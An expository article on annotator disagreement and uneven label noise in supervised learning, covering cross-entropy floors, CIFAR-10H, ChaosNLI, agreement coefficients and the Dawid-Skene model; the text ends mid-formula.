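# Label ambiguity and annotator disagreement in supervised learning: how uneven label noise changes what models learn

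## Labels as draws from a distribution

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program fits a rule to examples that come with answers. When the answers are categories, the rule is called a classifier. It takes an example, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a category or a probability for each category. In many datasets, the answers come from annotators, people who examine an example (called an instance, or x) and choose a category for it. The category recorded in the dataset is the instance's training label.

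Annotators sometimes disagree. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts questions on which people mostly agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, with questions such as whether a comment is toxic, where several answers can be reasonable. Some disagreement comes from annotation errors, which are labels that the annotator would withdraw on reflection. Ambiguity is the disagreement that remains when every annotator is careful and competent. Both vary from instance to instance, so the labels used to train a classifier are nearly unanimous for some instances and close to a coin toss for others. Research on label noise and annotator disagreement examines the causes of this unevenness and its effects on the trained model.

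### Two photographs

Suppose that people are labelling photos as "cat" or "dog". Photo A is sharp, and 98% of the people who might label it would answer "cat" and 2% "dog". Photo B is small and blurred, and the split would be 60% to 40%. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a real dataset of this kind. It contains 511,400 judgements of 10,000 images by workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels and received about 51 judgements, each assigning it to one of ten categories.

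The percentages for a photo make up its label distribution, π(x), which gives the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a stated population would assign each label to instance x. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) treats each annotator's label as an independent draw from π(x). The randomness can come entirely from which annotator is picked. If 60% of people always label photo B "cat" and 40% always label it "dog", a randomly picked annotator will say "cat" with probability 0.6. The population matters because veterinarians might split differently from crowd workers on the same photo.

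Researchers cannot observe π(x) directly, so they usually estimate it as the share of annotators who chose each category. The estimate is more precise with more annotators. With 50 labels per photo, the share of "cat" answers typically misses the true value by about 7 percentage points for photo B and 2 for photo A.

Most datasets keep much less than that. A single label, from one annotator, is one draw from π(x), so it is the minority answer 2% of the time for photo A and 40% of the time for photo B. A vote label is the category that wins a majority among several annotators. With three annotators, "cat" wins on photo B if all three choose it or exactly two do:

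0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The minority answer therefore still wins 35.2% of the time, a small improvement on 40%. On photo A it wins about 0.1% of the time. A vote of 101 people picks "cat" for photo B about 98% of the time, and the dataset then contains the same entry for both photos. A very large vote reliably finds the more popular answer, but it records photo B as if it were certain.

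Single labels and vote labels are both hard labels, which put all the probability on one category. A soft label spreads it, for instance 0.6 on "cat" and 0.4 on "dog". *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) treats an ordinary hard label as a soft label estimated from one annotator. This estimate is very noisy but right on average, because many single labels for photo B would average out to 0.6 and 0.4. Vote labels are not right on average, because many majority votes of three annotators would average out to 0.648 and 0.352.

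### Cross-entropy and its floor

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, given the recorded label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the average loss over the training data. Neural networks often use the log-loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is not obvious from one instance why this loss should favour accurate probabilities, since it ignores how the classifier divided the remaining probability among the other categories. The loss favours accurate probabilities only on average over many labels.

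Write f_c(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to category c. The average loss over annotators' possible answers, or expected cross-entropy, is

−Σ_c π_c(x) log f_c(x)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the two photos it comes out as follows.

| Probability the classifier gives to "cat" | Expected loss, photo A (98/2) | Expected loss, photo B (60/40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
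| 0.60 | 0.519 | **0.673** |
| 0.80 | 0.251 | 0.778 |
| 0.98 | **0.098** | 1.577 |
| 0.999 | 0.139 | 2.764 |

Each column is lowest where the prediction equals the photo's own label distribution. The reason is an identity that holds for any number of categories:

−Σ_c π_c log f_c = −Σ_c π_c log π_c + Σ_c π_c log(π_c / f_c)

The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of π(x), which measures how evenly the answers spread and does not depend on the classifier. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the label distribution to the prediction. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) gives the same split into entropy and excess. Because the divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, the entropy is the lowest expected loss any classifier can achieve, which is 0.098 nats for photo A and 0.673 for photo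 B. A 50/50 guess comes close to that minimum on photo B, while an overconfident prediction of 98% "cat" adds 0.904 nats to it.

Cross-entropy shares this behaviour with the other strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory, in which each proper rule has its own entropy and divergence. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, is also strictly proper. Its lowest achievable average score is 0.0196 for photo A and 0.24 for photo B.

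Accuracy is a weaker measure because it corresponds to the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong category and 0 for a right one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this loss as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the 50% threshold a prediction falls. On photo B, a classifier that gives "cat" 51% and one that gives it 99% both have an expected error of 40%. The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label for every instance, which gives the lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error. With two categories, where η(x) is the probability of one of them, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) writes the Bayes error as the average of min{η(x), 1 − η(x)} over instances. If half the photos in a collection are like A and half are like B, the Bayes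 error is (0.02 + 0.40) / 2, or 21%.

A strictly proper loss is minimized by predicting the distribution of the labels in the dataset. If each label comes from one annotator, the best prediction for photo B is 60% "cat". If each label is the majority vote of three annotators, the best prediction is 64.8%, and it approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. These results assume that the loss is averaged over unlimited draws of the label. A real network is usually trained on one label per photo and may have enough parameters to reproduce every label, so whether its predictions come close to π(x) has to be tested empirically.

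### Uneven noise and two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians call noise homoscedastic when its level is the same for every input and heteroscedastic when it varies with the input. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) uses the same terms for neural networks. Label noise is heteroscedastic across the two photos because the variance of a label coded as 0 or 1, π(1 − π), is about twelve times as large for photo B as for photo A. A homoscedastic collection with a 79/21 split on every photo would have the same average minority rate, 21%, so that average is not enough to distinguish the two collections.

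A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the frequencies with which the outcomes occur, but it can still give the wrong probability for every example. A classifier that answers "79% cat" to every photo in the half-and-half collection is perfectly calibrated, since 79% of the labels drawn there are "cat", yet 79% is not the correct probability for any of the photos. Its expected cross-entropy is 0.514 nats, while the minimum achievable by a classifier that can distinguish the blurred photos from the rest is 0.386 nats. Ushio and colleagues make the general point using the same kind of constant prediction, equal to the overall frequency of a class.

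The gap between 0.514 and 0.386 differs in kind from the floor. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even with more training data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and, in the standard account, is removed by more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as how a coin will land, but a dictionary settles only the meaning of the word. Silva Filho and colleagues apply the distinction to the terms in the cross-entropy identity, calling the expected divergence between a model's prediction and the true class probabilities the epistemic loss, and the remainder the irreducible or aleatoric loss.

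The boundary depends on the set-up, however. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, a sharper copy of photo B could change a 60/40 split to 98/2. The annotators' instructions matter too. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) treats the source of uncertainty and its reducibility as separate questions, and gives the example that variation in people's answers is a property of the data, yet better annotation guidelines can reduce it. The 0.673 nats of photo B are therefore a floor only for that image, that population and those instructions.

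The opposite exception is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge but does not shrink with more data of the same kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem with two regions. All training data comes from the first, where labels are fair coin flips, while a single hidden bit fixes every label in the second. A million more examples from the first region would provide no information about that bit, but one example from the second would reveal it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data one can collect. This matters for annotation because a second label for photo B and a label for a new photo provide different information.

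### Two readings of disagreement

Everything so far describes how annotators answer. It leaves open what their answers are evidence of, and the literature has two positions on that.

On the hidden-label reading, each instance has one correct answer, the clean label, and annotators who depart from it have made a mistake. The classic statement is by Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who worked on patient records and wanted to estimate how often each observer errs even though the true response is unavailable. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, summarise the models that followed. Each instance i has a hidden label z_i, each annotator j has parameters a_j such as a table of error rates, and the model gives the probability p(y_ij | z_i, a_j) of the label that annotator j assigns. Fitting the model means choosing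 the error rates that make all the recorded labels most probable, summed over the possible values of z_i. (Simpler noise models drop the individual annotators and let the clean label flip with some probability.)

On the distribution reading, the model's target is π(x) itself. Plank calls plausible differences in annotation "human label variation" and prefers this term to "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all hold. Peterson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of training, because the most popular label is an optimal substitute for the whole distribution only if every other category has probability zero.

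The hidden-label and distribution readings rank predictions differently. Suppose the animal in photo B is a cat, and one classifier gives "cat" 99% while another gives it 60%. Under the hidden-label reading, both classifiers are correct, and the more confident one has the lower cross-entropy, 0.01 against 0.51. Under the distribution reading, the 60% prediction matches the label distribution exactly and has a loss of 0.673, while the 99% prediction has a loss of 1.848. If the animal is a dog instead, both classifiers and 60% of the annotators are wrong under the hidden-label reading, but the losses under the distribution reading stay the same.

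The two readings also give extra labels different uses. On the hidden-label reading, suppose each annotator is independently right about photo B with probability 0.6, and cats and dogs are equally common. Six votes for "cat" and four for "dog" then make "cat" 69% likely. Sixty votes against forty make it more than 99.9% likely, although the proportions are the same. On the distribution reading, the same hundred labels only estimate the 60/40 split more precisely, and the uncertainty between "cat" and "dog" remains.

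Which reading fits depends a good deal on the question. Photo B has a fact behind it, because an animal stood in front of the camera, and so does a patient's record. What fact would settle whether a comment is toxic is much harder to say. Hidden-label models have a drawback even where there is a fact, because, as Xu and Jurgens observe, they attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators when it may come from an ambiguous item. The distribution reading has the reverse weakness, because it includes careless clicks in π(x) along with considered judgements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues for preserving legitimate variation and separates it from labels given for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction or a faulty interface, which annotator training and clearer guidelines can reduce.

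The share of annotators who choose a label can also differ from the probability that the label is correct. Although Peterson and colleagues propose the human label distribution as an improved estimate of the probability of each category given the image, 60% of people saying "cat" to photo B does not mean that 60% of equally blurred photos show cats. Ushio and colleagues used the CIFAR-10H labels to compute the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve, for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The result was higher than the test error of an existing image classifier. The CIFAR-10H workers had labelled the shrunken images, but the classifier was scored against the original labels, which behave as if someone had assigned them before the shrinking, so the computed minimum did not apply to the classifier's task.

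## What studies with many labels per example have found

Most datasets have one to five labels per example, so much of what researchers know about how human answers vary comes from a few projects that paid for dozens per example.

### CIFAR-10H

For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people and paid each $1.50 for about 15 minutes of work. Each participant sorted 200 images, 20 from each category, by clicking one of the ten category names arranged around the picture. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The other 2,557 participants made the 511,400 judgements, between 47 and 63 for each image.

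Most images caused little disagreement. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, computed the entropy of the answers to each image and found that the entropies roughly follow a power law. Many images have an entropy near zero, and a long tail of images divided people. Peterson and colleagues reported that about 30% of the images account for most of the uncertainty. People most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. These class-level figures average over very different photographs. For example, the rate at which people call cats dogs includes answers to both sharp and blurred pictures of cats.

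The amount of disagreement also depends on the choice of images. Peterson and colleagues picked CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct objects that a modest number of responses would reveal little. The rate of disagreement in CIFAR-10H is therefore a poor estimate of how often people disagree about photographs in general, though the dataset is still good evidence of how unevenly disagreement can fall across images.

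### ChaosNLI

In natural language inference, annotators decide whether a context makes a statement definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One context describes a person gliding with a parachute, and the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Of 100 annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Both answers are easy to defend, depending on whether one takes gliding with a parachute to mean a safe descent.

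*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 existing items. Two of its three parts come from SNLI, whose contexts are image captions, and MNLI, which draws on many genres of text. The third comes from αNLI, which gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two events is more likely to connect them. In one story, Uncle Jock becomes rich and is poor again a year later. For the event in between, 48 annotators chose that he spent his money on extravagant things, and 52 chose that he managed it poorly.

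Nie and colleagues expected honest annotators to disagree, so they judged the quality of the work with a separate set of easy items, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had given the same answer. New annotators had to get five of these right before starting, and about 10% of the later items were hidden checks of the same kind. Anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%, or who missed four in a row, lost access to the task. For SNLI and MNLI, 39.9% of candidates failed the entrance test. Even the annotators who stayed were about 92% accurate on the easy items, so a label that received three or four votes out of 100 may reflect only mistakes.

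With 100 labels, the most popular answer often differed from the one on record.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Items | Earlier labels per item | Items whose majority label changed | Changes as a share of the full development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% | 5.1% |

The last column matters because Nie and colleagues relabelled the whole αNLI development set (data used to check models during development), but only the SNLI and MNLI items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. The shares for the full SNLI and MNLI sets are small because the relabelled items make up only about 15% of each. They are also minimums, because items with four or five matching votes kept their old labels, and a few of those might have changed if relabelled.

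Luck in the original votes could explain much of the change. Suppose people are divided between two labels for an item, a proportion p choose the more popular one, and five annotators vote 3–2. The less popular label then leads with probability 1 − p, which is 40% for a 60/40 item and 25% for a 75/25 item. We would therefore expect change rates of 25% and 32% from moderately divided items even if nobody had changed their opinion.

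Chance does not explain all of the changes, however, because it should move items in both directions. In the MNLI part, the number of items with an entailment majority rose from 513 to 741, while the number with a neutral majority fell from 721 to 583. Nie and colleagues suggest that the mixture of genres may be responsible. Another possible cause is the change of annotators and instructions, in which case the two rounds sampled from somewhat different label distributions.

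The selection also affects the distribution of entropy. In αNLI, where the researchers relabelled everything, people nearly all agreed on many items and split almost evenly on many others, with fewer items in between. The entropy distributions for SNLI and MNLI each have a single peak because the selection removed most of the easy items. A pilot collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

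### One peak or several

Three categories may be too coarse to show what kind of disagreement annotators have. Annotators who choose different labels might hold nearly the same view but fall on either side of a boundary, or they might understand the sentence in incompatible ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tried to distinguish these cases by collecting graded judgements. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets to 50 people, who moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they kept 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each, and rescaled the ratings to account for differences in how people used the slider.

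Their test assumes that noise around a single true answer would produce one bell curve, wider for harder pairs. For every pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single Gaussian (a bell curve) and a mixture that could use several Gaussians. They then compared how probable each model made the ten held-out ratings. For most pairs, the mixture did no better. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-out ratings better, so the extra curves captured a pattern that other annotators reproduced. In 20% of the pairs, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the mixture's weight.

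In a smaller experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, raters disagreed more when they were given more context. The experiment showed raters two words, then two sentences containing those words, then a sentence with a paragraph before it. The average variance of the rescaled ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. The authors call this result exploratory, partly because longer texts are more tiring to judge.

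A newer study, *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), found single peaks in people's likelihood ratings. It used 105 items from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning that pairs each everyday event with two possible consequences. Splitting each item in two gave 210 items with one consequence each, such as whether someone with a flat bicycle tyre pumped air into it. For each item, 25 to 30 people rated the likelihood of the consequence from 0 to 100. A statistical test for multiple peaks did not reject a single peak for any item. The ratings were also stable. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the original averages. People agreed most on consequences that they considered very likely or very unlikely, and they did not closely agree on a medium likelihood for any item.

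The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kamath and colleagues chose items that vary in likelihood, gave raters a guide to the scale and corrected their answers to five practice items, all of which leaves less room for rival interpretations. Their test also has limited power with fewer than 30 ratings per item, so it can miss a second peak. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's method can suggest two peaks where there is only one, because two Gaussians can fit a lopsided distribution better than a single Gaussian does. The 20% figure therefore counts pairs that a single Gaussian fits poorly, and some of these may not have two distinct groups of annotators.

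With the handful of labels in an ordinary dataset, such tests are hopeless. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, worked with ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic text, in datasets averaging about 4, 11 and 5 ratings per item. They point out that measures of bimodality become unstable with about five ratings, and propose a simpler index of opposition:

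2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Here P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. A joke about Donald Trump and fake news received three ratings of "not offensive" and three of "offensive", so its index is 1, the maximum. The index is still sensitive to individual annotators. If four people choose the low end and a fifth clicks the high end by mistake, it rises from 0 to 0.4.

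Zhang and Çöltekin also trained models to predict the variance of an item's ratings from its text alone. The rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was about 0.3 to 0.45. Models can therefore learn some of the unevenness from the text, although these models underestimated the variance of the most divided items.

### Expert panels

Specialists also disagree more on some cases than on others. Elmore, Longton, Carney and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each from a pool of 240 cases, which produced 6,900 diagnoses, or about 29 per case. A panel of three experienced pathologists set the reference diagnosis for each case, first working independently and then settling their differences in discussion. Before the discussion, all three agreed on 75% of the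 cases.

The 115 pathologists matched the reference in 75.3% of their diagnoses. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer and 87% for benign tissue without abnormal cells, but only 48% for atypia, an intermediate category in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of cases, and the researchers included far more atypia than a pathologist would normally see. They scored every diagnosis against a single reference, in keeping with the hidden-label reading of disagreement. That reference is less certain for atypia, since a different panel of three might have reached a different consensus.

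### How many labels a reliable estimate needs

If a proportion π of the population would choose a label, the share who choose it among m randomly drawn annotators has a standard error of

√(π(1 − π) / m)

This is the typical distance between the observed share and the true one. The table gives this distance for the 98/2 and 60/40 photographs from the previous section, along with the average entropy one would compute for the 60/40 photograph.

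| Labels per instance | Standard error, 98/2 | Standard error, 60/40 | Average computed entropy, 60/40 (true value 0.673 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.556 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.663 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.668 |

With five labels, a 60/40 item is almost impossible to distinguish from an 80/20 or a 40/60 one. Fifty labels give a usable estimate, and doubling to 100 improves it only modestly, because halving the error takes four times as many labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives the average squared error of the estimated distribution, summed over any number of categories, as (1 − Σ_c π_c²) / m, where π_c is the true share of category c and m is the number of labels. The numerator is 0.48 for a 60/40 item and 0.04 for a 98/2 item, so the first needs about twelve times as many labels for the same precision. Collecting the same number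 of labels for every item therefore wastes money on the clear cases, and Zhang and Çöltekin suggest assigning more annotators to the items most likely to divide people.

To measure this kind of error, Nie and colleagues had a separate group of annotators provide another 100 labels for each of 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. The majority labels of the two groups matched on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Sampling error alone can produce mismatches like these. If the population splits 55/45 on an item, two random groups of 100 will favour different labels about 27% of the time.

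Entropy has a further problem, because estimates from few labels are too low on average as well as imprecise. The extreme case is a single label, which always gives an entropy of zero. With two labels for a 60/40 item, the annotators agree 52% of the time, giving an entropy of zero, and disagree 48% of the time, giving 0.693 nats. The average is 0.333, about half the true value of 0.673. The general rule is an exact identity, in which π̂ is the distribution estimated from the sample, H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

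average of H(π̂) = H(π) − average of KL(π̂ ‖ π)

Since the divergence is never negative, the entropy of a sample is too low on average. Chance makes small samples lopsided, so they look more unanimous than the population. For larger samples the shortfall is approximately (K − 1) / 2m, where m is the number of labels and K is the number of categories that people actually use for the instance. With 50 labels and two categories, it is about 0.01 nats, which is small compared with 0.673 nats but about a tenth of the 98/2 photo's 0.098 nats.

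The bias matters when researchers compare datasets, since one with five labels per item will appear more unanimous than one with a hundred even if the underlying distributions are identical. Unanimity among five people is also weak evidence of a clear case, because five annotators all agree on a 60/40 item about 9% of the time. For variance, Zhang and Çöltekin remove the bias exactly by dividing the summed squared deviations by m − 1 instead of m.

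### What an agreement coefficient hides

Researchers usually summarise disagreement with one number for the whole dataset. Raw agreement is misleading because people who answer at random will sometimes coincide, and will do so often if one category dominates. Chance-corrected coefficients allow for this. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha, which for unordered categories and many labels is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

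D_o is the observed disagreement, the probability that two annotators give the same instance different labels. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, the probability that two labels drawn at random from the entire dataset differ. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree, and 0 when two labels for the same instance differ as often as two labels drawn at random from the entire dataset.

Suppose that annotators split 98/2 on half the photographs in a collection and 60/40 on the other half, and that cats and dogs are equally common within each half. Two annotators disagree on a 98/2 photo with probability 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04, and on a 60/40 photo with probability 0.48, for an average of 0.26. Two labels drawn at random from the whole collection differ half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.26/0.5, or 0.48. A second collection in which every photo splits 84.7/15.3, again with equally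 many cats and dogs, has the same average disagreement and the same alpha. Its labels are equally noisy on every photo, whereas labels in the first collection match the majority 98% of the time on half the photos and only 60% of the time on the rest. Computing alpha separately for the two halves of the first collection gives 0.92 and 0.04.

Alpha also depends on how common the categories are. If "cat" is the popular answer for every photo in the first collection, 79% of all labels are "cat" and the disagreement expected by chance falls to 0.33. Alpha then drops to 0.22, even though annotators disagree about each photo as much as before. A low alpha can therefore result from careless annotators, ambiguous instances or one dominant category, and telling these causes apart requires the labels for individual instances.

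### Models on clear and divided items

Nie and colleagues grouped the ChaosNLI items by the entropy of their labels and tested language models such as BERT and RoBERTa on each group. Accuracy against the new majority label fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where some models did no better than chance. Most of the remaining errors on these benchmarks were thus on items that annotators disagreed on.

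Part of that fall occurs because the majority label is close to arbitrary when people split almost evenly, and even a second group of 100 people often fails to reproduce it. For divided items, it is fairer to measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the human label distribution. Nie and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. On MNLI, the second group of annotators was 0.07 away from the first, while every model was at least 0.30 away, no closer than a guess that gives each label the same probability. The models had learned to predict single labels, so their probabilities were of little use for predicting how people would divide.

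Later models have improved only modestly on these items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 of the MNLI items. The models differed from the majority label of the 100 annotators on 28% to 36% of those items. The best model of 2020 differed on 36% of the full MNLI part, and the second human group differed on 14% of its 200 items.

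Kamath and colleagues report the closest recent counterpart to the 2020 finding. They gave their 210 items to eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and collected 30 ratings per item from each. The models' ratings were closest to people's for consequences that people considered very likely or very unlikely, and furthest away for those in between. A new group of people matched the original ratings about equally well across the scale. The models' repeated answers also varied less than people's answers, and neither a higher sampling temperature (which makes outputs more random) nor instructions to adopt different personas raised the variation to the human level.

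Li and colleagues had 32 language models label ChaosNLI items and used their votes to estimate the distribution of human labels. The estimate was about as accurate as one from 2.3 human labels per item on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI. Extrapolation suggests that even an unlimited number of similar models would be no more accurate than 4 human labels per item. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a single model that predicted the annotator distribution directly did slightly better, matching the accuracy of about five labels per item. Its error was still three times what annotator sampling would explain, although its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

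However, models' answers do reflect human disagreement to some extent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt changes most models' answers more often on texts where human coders disagreed than on texts where they agreed.

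## Why annotators disagree, and how ambiguity is told apart from error

Label counts show how annotators split on an item but not why, because different causes can produce the same counts. Researchers have catalogued these causes and built statistical models to separate them. More recently, they have asked annotators to explain and reconsider their labels.

### Sources of disagreement

Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into properties of the data, the design of the task, and the annotators themselves. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, use a similar division for language inference. They examined 450 ChaosNLI items and 60 further items on which five annotators had produced no majority, and assigned them to ten finer categories.

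Some items leave out information that an annotator needs. In one item, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods, and annotators judge whether it follows that Sir James thinks it's absurd. A nod probably means agreement, but the text doesn't confirm it. Of the 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment and 35 chose neutral.

Other items have several valid readings. In one context, a park opened in 1935 and received Corbett's name after India became independent, and the statement to judge is "The park used to be named after Corbett." Annotators split almost evenly, with 36 for entailment, 34 for neutral and 30 for contradiction. "Used to" can imply that the park has since lost the name, and the answer also depends on when one judges the statement.

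Vague instructions and overlapping classes cause disagreement too. Some language inference items, for example, pair two questions, and a question is neither correct nor incorrect. For "Where is art?" followed by "What is the place of virtue?", 59 annotators chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction. The guidelines do not define the difference between those two labels for questions.

Some annotators differ from one another consistently across items. In *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, Gantt, Kane and White (2020) compared slider ratings of the same 20 sentence pairs and found that their distribution varied widely from person to person. They then trained models on two datasets that identify the annotator behind each label. One model added a constant shift for each annotator, such as a leaning towards "neutral". Another gave each annotator a separate final layer, which could represent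 a different way of interpreting the sentences. For annotators seen in training, the model with constant shifts predicted labels better than any model that ignores who is answering could, and the separate layers did not reliably improve on it. Gantt and colleagues infer that consistent differences between annotators are substantial but fairly shallow, and mostly concern how people use the response scale. However, their datasets consist of template sentences such as "Someone knew that something happened", which leave little room for different interpretations. The differences appear to go deeper on social questions. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which judgements of toxicity vary with political attitudes, and in which members of a community label gang-related language differently from academics.

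Finally, annotators make mistakes. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the context says that Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the statement says that they helped to convert them. One annotator chose entailment, explaining that "the speaker does not understand", although the text has no speaker. The annotator later rejected that label.

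In the first 400 items that Jiang and de Marneffe examined, the most common possible source of disagreement was an inference that is probable but not certain, like the one about the nod. This was the only category assigned to 29% of the items they could classify. The meaning of a particular word accounted for another 17%. The researchers did not ask the annotators, so these categories are their own explanations of why people might differ. Items with a possible source of disagreement can also produce strong agreement. In eight of the ten categories, between 12% and 26% of the items had at least 80 of 100 votes for one label. One statement added the words "said the report" to a fact from the context, which strictly makes it neutral, but 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an item has only one defensible answer.

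Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that a label distribution can reflect different states of mind. In the nod example, each annotator may be about two-thirds sure that Sir James agrees, and the 63 votes may reflect that shared uncertainty. In the park example, each annotator may be quite certain, having settled on one reading without noticing the others. The distribution then shows how common each reading is, and any given annotator may not hold the intermediate belief it seems to express.

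### What counts cannot show

Suppose that a fraction c of the labels for a photo are random clicks between "cat" and "dog", and that a fraction q of the careful labels are "cat". The overall share of "cat" labels is

s = (1 − c) × q + c / 2

A 60% share is compatible with any of the following combinations.

| Random clicks (c) | Careful labels that are "cat" (q) | All labels that are "cat" (s) |
|---|---|---|
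| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 60% |

The top row describes an ambiguous photo labeled by careful annotators, and the bottom row describes an easy photo labeled by careless ones. In both cases each new annotator says "cat" with probability 0.6, so any given set of votes is just as likely under either explanation. Collecting a thousand more labels would give a more precise estimate of s but no information about c or q.

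Labels that the same annotators gave to other items help tell ambiguity apart from error. Annotators who click at random 80% of the time will split 60/40 even on a sharp photo of a cat, while careful annotators will nearly all agree.

Asking annotators to label the same item twice can separate firm differences between people from inconsistency within a person, but easy items are needed to show whether the inconsistency comes from carelessness. If 60% of annotators firmly see a cat and 40% firmly see a dog, everyone will give the same answer both times. If 80% of all labels are random clicks, made afresh each time, a person's two answers will match only 52% of the time. But they will also match 52% of the time if every annotator is careful, torn between the two animals, and leans slightly towards "cat". Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators answered inconsistently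 about 25% of the time.

Annotators' written reasons provide more direct evidence than labels, because they can show that someone misread the text or found a reading that others missed. But they are expensive to collect, so most research has relied on labels alone.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene model estimates how reliable each annotator is from their labels on other items. Let p_k be the share of items whose hidden class, or clean label, is k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that j records class l when the hidden class is k. The key assumption is that annotators answer independently of one another once the hidden class is fixed (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019).

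The hidden classes and each annotator's error rates are both unknown, but we can estimate either from the other. Expectation–maximization (EM), the procedure that fits the model, starts from a guess at the classes, such as the majority vote, and alternates between the two estimates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas.

The E-step computes the probability w_i(k) that item i belongs to class k, given the current error rates. It multiplies the share of class k by the probability of each label y_ij that the item received, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

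w_i(k) ∝ p_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

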